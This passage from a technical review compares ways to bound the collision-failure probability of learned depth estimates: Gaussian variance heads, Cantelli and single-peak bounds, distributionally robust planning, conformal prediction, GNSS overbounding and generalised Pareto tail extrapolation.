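| Compact summary, log-normal | 0.215 | 0.663 | 0.259 |
| Compact summary, evidential | 0.278 | 0.804 | 0.218 |

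The Gaussian network ranks its errors best on both inputs, narrowly ahead of the evidential network. The evidential network has the most accurate depth on one input and the least accurate on the other, so no loss is best throughout. With ten time slices, the log-normal network ranked errors better than any network in the table, with an area of 0.179, but Bergkvist and colleagues did not train a Gaussian network on that input. All results come from one test flight in one room.

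*ProDepth* (Woo, Lee et al., 2024) found a similarly small difference between using a Gaussian and a Laplace distribution. The system combines a depth distribution from one image with evidence from several images, and relies more on the single image in areas where objects are moving. The final depth had a mean relative error of 0.095 with the Gaussian and 0.096 with the Laplace. The network learned its σ from differences in image brightness, so this result is only weak evidence about the distribution of depth errors.

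Neither comparison measured coverage or counted rare failures. An engineer can reasonably keep a Gaussian loss for training, since it recovers the correct mean and variance under any error distribution. The engineer can then choose the distribution for failure probabilities separately, using recorded residuals.

### Predicting the failure directly

An engineer can also bypass σ and train a network to output the probability of failure p. For each recorded image, the label f is 1 if the failure event occurred and 0 otherwise. The usual loss is

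−[f log p + (1 − f) log(1 − p)].

Averaged over many similar images, the training loss is lowest when p, the predicted probability of failure, equals the fraction that failed. This method requires no assumption about the shape of the depth error distribution, but it requires many examples of failure. If one scene in 1,000 fails, 10,000 labelled scenes contain only about ten failures, which is too few to learn what dangerous scenes look like. The engineer must also relabel the data and retrain the network whenever the safe distance changes. The network can still be overconfident on unfamiliar scenes, for the same reasons as a variance head.

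*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes several earlier systems of this kind. One predicts from an image whether a vision system will succeed, another predicts whether a drone will fail to detect obstacles, and a third also uses the robot's location and its past failures there. All of them need labelled examples of failures before the robot starts work.

Rabiee and Biswas instead let the robots collect the labels. A fleet might use stereo cameras for depth, with expensive laser scanners on only a few robots. The differences between the camera and laser depths serve as examples of the camera's errors. Robots without a better sensor can compare an early estimate with a later, more accurate one, or process the recordings offline with an algorithm too slow to run on the move.

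A separate network learns to predict the distribution of these errors from the raw sensor data. It works with any depth system, including one that outputs no σ, and can keep learning where the robot operates. The engineer has to update it whenever the depth system changes. It cannot learn about errors that the better sensor shares or does not record.

For a moving robot, the important quantity is its clearance, the smallest gap between the robot and any obstacle along its planned path. *MonoMPC* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict the mean and standard deviation of this clearance from the robot's state, its planned movements and the estimated depth, represented as a set of points. This avoids combining the failure probabilities of thousands of correlated pixels.

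The training data must include both safe and unsafe paths, each with its true minimum clearance. Sharma and colleagues consider these labels easier to obtain than collision probabilities. They first used the Gaussian loss alone but found that it did not constrain σ enough. For example, if a robot with a radius of 0.3 m has a predicted clearance of 0.5 m from its centre, the Gaussian probability of a collision is 0.003% with σ = 0.05 m but 31% with σ = 0.4 m. With the larger σ, the robot would avoid a path that is actually free.

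They therefore added a second output that classifies each path as safe or unsafe using random samples from the predicted Gaussian. The classification errors help train σ, so σ must be useful for telling safe paths from dangerous ones. In experiments with real robots, the system had fewer collisions than planners that built maps directly from the estimated depth.

The method still assumes that the predicted clearance is Gaussian. The planner also minimises a score based on how far the sampled clearances fall short of the robot's radius, rather than minimising a collision probability. Because the score comes from a limited number of samples, it is a poor measure of rare events. If the predicted probability of a collision is one in 1,000 and the planner draws 100 samples, there is a 90% chance that none of them contains a collision.

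## Bounding the failure probability without assuming a Gaussian tail

Replacing the Gaussian with another distribution requires a guess about the tail, and predicting failures directly requires many recorded failures. Without either, an engineer can still compute an upper limit on the failure probability. The limit is usually far higher than the Gaussian figure, and how much higher depends on what the engineer assumes.

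### Bounds from the mean and variance

Suppose that the engineer trusts μ and σ for a pixel but knows nothing else about the errors. If the safe distance s is k = (μ − s)/σ standard deviations below the prediction, Cantelli's inequality of 1928 gives

P(Y ≤ s) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

To prove the bound, let X = (μ − Y)/σ, which has mean 0 and variance 1. The quantity (1 + kX)²/(1 + k²)² is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever X ≥ k, so its average is at least P(X ≥ k). The average of (1 + kX)² is 1 + k², so the average of the whole quantity is 1/(1 + k²), and therefore P(X ≥ k) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

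For the pixel with μ = 4 m, σ = 0.4 m and s = 2 m, k is 5 and Cantelli's limit is 1/26, or 3.8%, whereas the Gaussian probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) shows that the limit cannot be lowered without further assumptions, because one distribution reaches it exactly. For this pixel, that distribution puts the surface at 2 m with probability 1/26 and at 4.08 m otherwise. The edge of an object can produce errors of this kind. The earlier pixel that showed either a post at 1.8 m or a wall at 4.07 m reaches Cantelli's limit for a distance of 1.8 m.

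If the distribution has a single peak and k² is at least 5/3, the limit falls to

P(Y ≤ s) ≤ 4/(9(1 + k²)),

which is 1.7% at 5σ. The worst case now has 94.9% of the probability at 4.08 m and spreads the rest evenly between 4.08 m and 0.96 m. If the distribution is also symmetric, the limit is 2/(9k²), or 0.89%.

The two-sided bounds apply to the relative-error definition of failure and are 1/k² for any distribution and 4/(9k²) for a single-peaked one when k is above 1.63. For this pixel, 1 m is 2.5σ, so the bounds on the probability of a larger error are 16% and 7.1%, compared with 1.2% for the Gaussian. The bounds are therefore much less conservative for moderate errors than for very large ones.

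All these limits fail if σ is wrong. If σ is too small by a factor of 2.4, the median in the audit by Deng and colleagues, a safe distance set 5σ away is only 2.1 true standard deviations away, and Cantelli's limit rises to 19%. A bias also invalidates Cantelli's formula, but if σ is the root-mean-square error, bias included, the limit 1/k² holds whatever the bias is. At 5σ that limit is 4%, compared with 3.8% from Cantelli's formula.

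The assumption that the error distribution has a single peak also needs checking. *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Arbitrarily Disturbed LTI Systems* (Priore and Oishi, 2023) recommends inspecting the empirical distribution of at least 10,000 samples. For depth, this check can mislead because it has to pool many pixels. The error distribution at each edge pixel may have two peaks, but if the gap between them varies from pixel to pixel, the pooled residuals can still have only one. Cantelli's limit is the better choice near edges because it doesn't require a single peak.

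### Chance constraints for the worst distribution

A planner can turn these limits into safety margins. It considers a whole set of possible distributions, called an ambiguity set, and accepts a position only if the collision probability is low enough under the worst of them. Control engineers call this a distributionally robust chance constraint. If the set contains every distribution with the given mean and variance, setting Cantelli's limit equal to ε and solving for k gives the margin

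μ − s ≥ √((1 − ε)/ε) · σ.

The planner needs no more computation than with a Gaussian, since only the multiple of σ changes.

| Assumption about the errors | Limit at 5σ | Margin for 3% | Margin for one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.88σ | 4.75σ |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 0.89% | 2.72σ | 471σ |
| Single peak | 1.7% | 3.72σ | 667σ |
| Mean and variance only | 3.8% | 5.69σ | 1,000σ |

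With a 3% limit, σ = 0.4 m and a safe distance of 2 m, the Gaussian planner accepts predicted depths from 2.75 m. If it assumes only that the error distribution has a single peak, the minimum rises to 3.49 m, which a robot in a large room could tolerate. With no assumption about shape, the minimum is 4.27 m, and the planner would reject the surface at 4 m. Lowering the limit to one in a million, still with no assumption about shape, would require a margin of 400 m. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (2015) compares similar assumptions for power grids, where the margin takes up generating capacity instead of space.

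Renganathan, Shames and Summers (2020), in *Towards Integrated Perception and Motion Planning with Distributionally Robust Risk Constraints*, simulated a robot among obstacles with a risk limit of 5%. At that limit, the margin is 4.36σ instead of the Gaussian 1.64σ. The planner stayed farther from the obstacles and treated some narrow gaps near the goal as too risky. They did not compare collision rates, so the simulation shows the drawbacks of the larger margin but not its benefit. They also assumed that the obstacles' positions were known exactly, so the uncertainty concerned only the robot.

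The extra margin needed for robustness grows with the number of obstacles, because the planner has to divide the permitted risk among them. With ten obstacles allotted 0.5% each, the Gaussian margin increases to 2.58σ and the robust one to 14.1σ. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (Gracia, Ho and colleagues, 2026) criticises planners that use the robust margin as overly cautious. It also points out that more data can't reduce this caution, because data can improve the estimates of the mean and variance but can't shrink the set of distributions that share them.

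Their alternative is the set of all distributions within a certain Wasserstein distance of the recorded data. This distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that none of the recorded errors would bring a surface within 1 m of the danger zone. Moving 2% of the probability into the zone then requires an average move of at least 0.02 m, so no distribution in a set with a radius of 0.02 m has a collision probability above 2%. The radius can shrink as more data are collected.

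The bound is impractical for very small failure probabilities. In this example, a limit of one in a million would need a radius of one micrometre. For a single depth, the radius needed to include the true distribution shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of samples, so with a σ of 0.4 m, reaching one micrometre would take on the order of a hundred billion samples. Gracia and colleagues note that, as far as they know, earlier planners of this type treat the radius as a tuning parameter. The true distribution may then lie outside the set, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

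A controller described as "robust" may still assume a Gaussian tail. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (2025), a driving controller that uses the outputs of an evidential network, replaces its original ambiguity set with a simpler one containing only Gaussians whose mean and variance lie within certain ranges. This protects it against a wrong μ or σ, but heavy-tailed errors can still push the failure probability above its limit. Suppose the mean is between 3.8 and 4.2 m and σ is between 0.3 and 0.6 m. The worst Gaussian gives a 0.13% probability of a depth below 2 m, while a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a mean of 4 m and σ = 0.4 m gives 0.16%.

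Priore and Oishi apply the single-peak bound to satellites that must meet without colliding. Their collision constraint uses the squared distance between vehicles, so it needs errors with a finite fourth moment, which a Student-t with three degrees of freedom does not have. The constraint for a single depth requires only a finite variance.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded errors instead of from σ alone. It works with any error distribution and any σ, even a badly calibrated one. For collision avoidance, the steps are:

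1. Record n scenes in the conditions of use. In each scene, compute (μ − y)/σ for every relevant pixel, where y is the true depth, and keep the largest value as the scene's score. A score of 3 means that some surface was three predicted standard deviations nearer than predicted, and none was worse.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate ε and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and call it q.
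4. In a new scene, treat every relevant surface as if it were at μ − qσ.

With probability at least 1 − ε, no relevant surface in the new scene is nearer than its lower limit. With 999 scenes and ε = 1%, q is the 990th smallest score. If q is 6.2, the planner treats the surface predicted at 4 m as if it were at 1.52 m. If the network had output half the σ everywhere, q would double and the limit would stay the same.

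The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the recorded scenes and the new one is equally likely. With 999 recorded scores, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the probability that it exceeds the 990th smallest recorded score is at most 1%. Exchangeability does not hold if the recorded scenes are consecutive video frames from one building and the robot then enters another.

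The rank argument also explains why n scenes are too few to certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). The new score may be the largest, and the recorded scores don't show how large it could be. With 98 scenes and ε = 1%, q would have to be the 99th smallest of 98 scores, so it is infinite. One more scene makes q finite. To certify a miss rate of one in a million, the engineer needs at least 999,999 scenes.

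For a fixed margin, the engineer can reverse the calculation by counting the scenes with a score of at least k, adding one and dividing by n + 1. If none of 999 scenes has a score of 5 or more, the result is 0.1%. Averaged over many possible sets of recordings, this figure is never below the true rate, but it can be too low for a particular set. To get a 95% confidence bound from the recorded set, the engineer has to use the 3/n rule, which gives 0.3%.

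The guarantee is also an average over new scenes, so, like overall coverage, it can hold even when errors are frequent in some kinds of scene. A robot that works only in glass lobbies may miss far more often than ε. Recalibrated confidences have the same problem in individual scenes.

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, applied the method to a four-legged robot that had to cross a room full of chairs. A pretrained network drew 3D boxes around the chairs, and each environment's score was how far the boxes had to grow on every side to enclose the real chairs. They took the worst case over a fixed set of robot positions. This matters because enlarging the boxes changes the robot's path and therefore what its camera sees. If they had calibrated only along the original path, the new views would not have been exchangeable with the recorded ones.

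They calibrated on simulated environments and aimed for safety in 85% of new ones. To be 99% sure that the particular calibration set achieved this, they lowered the permitted miss rate in the calculation from 15% to about 11%, based on 400 environments. This gave an inflation of 0.73 m. They also calibrated a version that averaged over positions instead of taking the worst, and its inflation was only 0.02 m.

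In 30 real chair arrangements, the robot with the larger inflation was safe in 90% of trials. The other version wrongly marked occupied space as free in every trial and hit a chair in half of them. Growing every chair by 0.73 m on each side would block many gaps, but the robot treated an area as occupied only if it was inside the boxes from every view so far, so it regained free space as it moved. Its paths were about as long as the other version's.

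The comparison strongly supports calibrating on the worst position. The evidence for the 85% figure is weaker, because 27 safe trials out of 30 are compatible with any true rate from about 73% to 98%. Moving from simulated to real rooms also breaks exchangeability unless the simulated rooms closely resemble the real ones. The method permits failure in 15% of environments, which is far from the rates in the Gaussian examples.

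### Overbounding in satellite navigation

Aircraft that navigate by satellite need much smaller failure probabilities. A receiver measures its distance to several satellites, and the error in its position is approximately a weighted sum of the errors in those distances. For each position, the system computes a protection level, a distance that the position error has at most an allowed probability of exceeding, such as one in a billion. Since the measurement errors have heavy tails, engineers replace their distribution with an overbound.

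For errors centred on zero, a distribution with cumulative function G overbounds one with cumulative function F if G(x) ≥ F(x) for all negative x and G(x) ≤ F(x) for all positive x. Large errors in either direction are then at least as probable under G as under F. To find a Gaussian overbound, the engineer increases the Gaussian's standard deviation until both conditions hold. Li and colleagues credit DeCleene with the proof, published in 2000, that the sum of the overbounds overbounds the sum of the errors if the errors are independent and all the distributions are symmetric with a single peak.

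For example, suppose a robot averages two independent measurements of its distance to a wall. Their errors follow the earlier mixture, with a standard deviation of 1.01 m for one measurement in twenty, 0.34 m for the others, and 0.4 m overall. The narrowest Gaussian that bounds this mixture at every distance has a standard deviation of 1.01 m. Averaging divides this by √2, giving 0.72 m. For a risk of one in a million, the protection level is 4.89 times that, or 3.5 m.

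The exact answer for the mixture is 2.6 m, so the overbound is 0.9 m larger than necessary. A plain Gaussian with σ = 0.4 m would give 1.4 m, which the real error exceeds about once in a thousand cases, 1,000 times as often as allowed. The overbound stays within the allowed rate because it describes the difficult measurements rather than the average ones.

Its weakness is that it treats all measurements as difficult. *Jackknife ARAIM* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found in worldwide simulations of GPS and Galileo that Gaussian error models pushed vertical protection levels above 60 m because Galileo's errors were heavy-tailed. Non-Gaussian bounds kept the levels below 40 m. The type of landing approach studied allows at most 35 m.

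Keeping the mixture gives a tighter result, but if each measurement has two components, the total can double with each measurement, reaching up to 4,096 after twelve. *Safe Two-Component Gaussian Mixture Reduction for Linear Error Propagation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the growing mixture with a two-component overbound after each addition. With twelve measurements, this took about 9 ms, compared with 167 ms for the exact calculation.

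### The Cauchy-Gaussian overbound

Li and colleagues reduce the waste with an overbound that follows a Cauchy distribution near the centre and a Gaussian in the tails. The Cauchy distribution has a sharp peak and heavy tails, so it can follow the centre of heavy-tailed data closely without falling below them farther out. But its tails, which give it infinite variance, are much too heavy for a protection level, so the Gaussian replaces them. Between the two curves, a straight segment of the cumulative curve touches both, which preserves the single peak that the proof for sums requires.

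They illustrate the method with a mixture in which 90% of errors have a standard deviation of 1 m and 10% have one of 10 m. The fitted Gaussian has a standard deviation of 8.72 m and the Cauchy a width of 0.83 m. The bound uses the Cauchy up to 12.76 m and the Gaussian from 22.55 m. The true probability of an error above +3 m is 3.9%. The Cauchy part gives 8.6%, but the Gaussian alone would give 37%.

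The Gaussian tail has a smaller standard deviation than the mixture's wider component (10 m), so it cannot bound the mixture at every distance. It falls below the mixture beyond about 37 m, probably because the fit covered only a finite range of errors. As this example shows, an overbound is reliable only over the range where it has been checked. For a single measurement and a risk of one in a billion, this Gaussian gives a protection level of 53 m, which the mixture exceeds about ten times as often as allowed.

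In simulated positioning with these errors, the new bound reduced the vertical protection level by 15% on average compared with a single Gaussian. Li and colleagues also tested it on an hour of measurements from Hong Kong, where buildings reflect the satellite signals. Those errors were biased and asymmetric, so the researchers used a pair of bounds, one for each side. The pair gave a protection level 21% lower on average than an older non-Gaussian bound and 48% lower than a two-step Gaussian method.

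No position error in the Hong Kong test exceeded its protection level, but this is weak evidence that the risk is as low as one in a billion. The largest vertical error was 2.89 m, and the test covered only 2,887 moments. Even if the true risk had been one in 10,000, there would have been a 75% chance of seeing no failure. The bound is based on 4,562 errors, which could support a rate as low as about 0.07% if they were independent, but any lower rate depends on the assumed Gaussian tail.

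### What carries over to learned depth

An engineer can overbound the standardised residuals of a depth network in the same way, separately for near and far surfaces. A planner can then use the overbound in place of the assumed Gaussian, with a safety margin over the recorded frequencies. A Gaussian overbound is especially convenient because it changes only σ, so the rest of the software can stay as it is.

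The calculation for sums is harder to transfer because it assumes independent errors. If the two measurements of the wall in the example share the same error, averaging them does not reduce it, and it exceeds the 3.5 m protection level 27 times as often as allowed. Depth measurements from nearby views have nearly the same error.

Errors that persist over time cause a related problem in a Kalman filter. *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure* (García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel, 2020) explains that ordinary overbounding applies only to estimates made from measurements at a single moment. For errors whose correlation decays exponentially, it derives a model that bounds the variance of the filter's error, but not the shape of its tail. If the time constant of the decay is between 10 and 100 seconds, the model uses 31.6 seconds and multiplies the variance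 of these errors by 3.16.

Satellite receivers and depth networks differ most in unusual conditions. Li and colleagues describe an overbound as the worst error distribution in the absence of hardware failure. Receivers handle failures separately, by checking satellites against one another and assigning a prior probability to each combination of faults. They can also exclude weak signals and satellites near the horizon, as Li and colleagues did. A depth network has no comparable list of faults. Nobody knows in advance how often it will encounter a mirror, fog or an unfamiliar kind of building, or how large the resulting error will be. An overbound fitted to recordings of ordinary rooms does not cover such cases.

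### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate probabilities beyond the largest recorded error. For most common distributions, the errors above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. If X = (μ − Y)/σ, then

P(X > k) ≈ p_u · [1 + ξ(k − u)/β]^(−1/ξ),

where p_u is the share of errors above the threshold, β is a width and ξ determines the shape. A positive ξ gives a power law, so a Student-t with three degrees of freedom has ξ = 1/3. As ξ approaches zero, the formula becomes exp(−(k − u)/β), which fits Gaussian and Laplace tails. A negative ξ means that the errors have a maximum. The engineer fits β and ξ to the errors above u and ignores the rest.

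The choice of threshold can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. Suppose errors follow the mixture with one difficult measurement in twenty, and a surface is predicted at 6 m with σ = 0.4 m. The surface is nearer than 2 m only if the error exceeds 10σ, which has a true probability of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶. The table uses exact probabilities to remove sampling noise, with β and ξ set to match the tail at 1σ and 2σ beyond the threshold.

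| Threshold | ξ | Estimated probability beyond 10σ | Estimate divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 0.45 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 150 |
| 3σ | −0.16 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 |
| 4σ | −0.16 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 |

At 2σ, errors come from both ordinary and difficult measurements, and the change from one to the other looks like a power law. Above 3σ, almost all errors come from the difficult measurements, whose Gaussian tail falls faster and faster. The fit therefore gives a maximum error of 11.8σ, although the mixture has no maximum. Analysts often look for a range of thresholds over which ξ is stable. Here ξ is stable from 3σ to 4σ, but the estimate is still about seven times too low.

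With real data, the estimate of ξ is also noisy. Only about 29 of 10,000 independent residuals from this mixture exceed 4σ, which gives ξ a standard error of about 0.16. The 95% range is roughly −0.5 to 0.15, so we cannot tell from the data whether the tail ends, falls exponentially or follows a power law. Lowering the threshold to 2σ provides about 190 errors but brings back the bias.

Li and colleagues mention an overbound by Larson and colleagues (2019) that combines a Gaussian centre with generalised Pareto tails. It bounds the tail of a single measurement tightly, but it need not be symmetric with a single peak, and nobody has proved that the bound still holds when errors are added together. For depth, extrapolation is most useful for comparing thresholds. If reasonable choices of threshold give probabilities that differ by a factor of 1,000, the recordings do not determine the probability.

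### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Main assumption | Data needed | Smallest probability it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance bounds | μ and σ are correct; the lower limit also needs a single peak | Enough to check μ and σ | Depends on the margin: 3.8% at 5σ, or 1.7% with a single peak |
| Conformal prediction | The new scene is exchangeable with the recorded ones | One score from each of n scenes | 1/(n + 1) on average, about 3/n with 95% confidence |
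| Overbounding | The real tail stays below the bound beyond the data; sums also need independent errors | Enough to check the bound at the required level | About 3/n from the data; lower only if the assumed tail is right |
| Generalised Pareto extrapolation | The tail already has its final form at the threshold | Dozens to hundreds of errors above the threshold | No fixed limit, but the mixture gave errors of 7 to 150 times at 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

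If no recorded score reaches 5, conformal prediction needs only 26 scenes to give a lower failure probability at 5σ than Cantelli's 3.8%, and 58 to give a lower one than the 1.7% bound for distributions with a single peak. An engineer who can record a few hundred independent scenes therefore has little reason to rely on bounds from μ and σ, unless the robot will work in places where σ is more trustworthy than the recordings.
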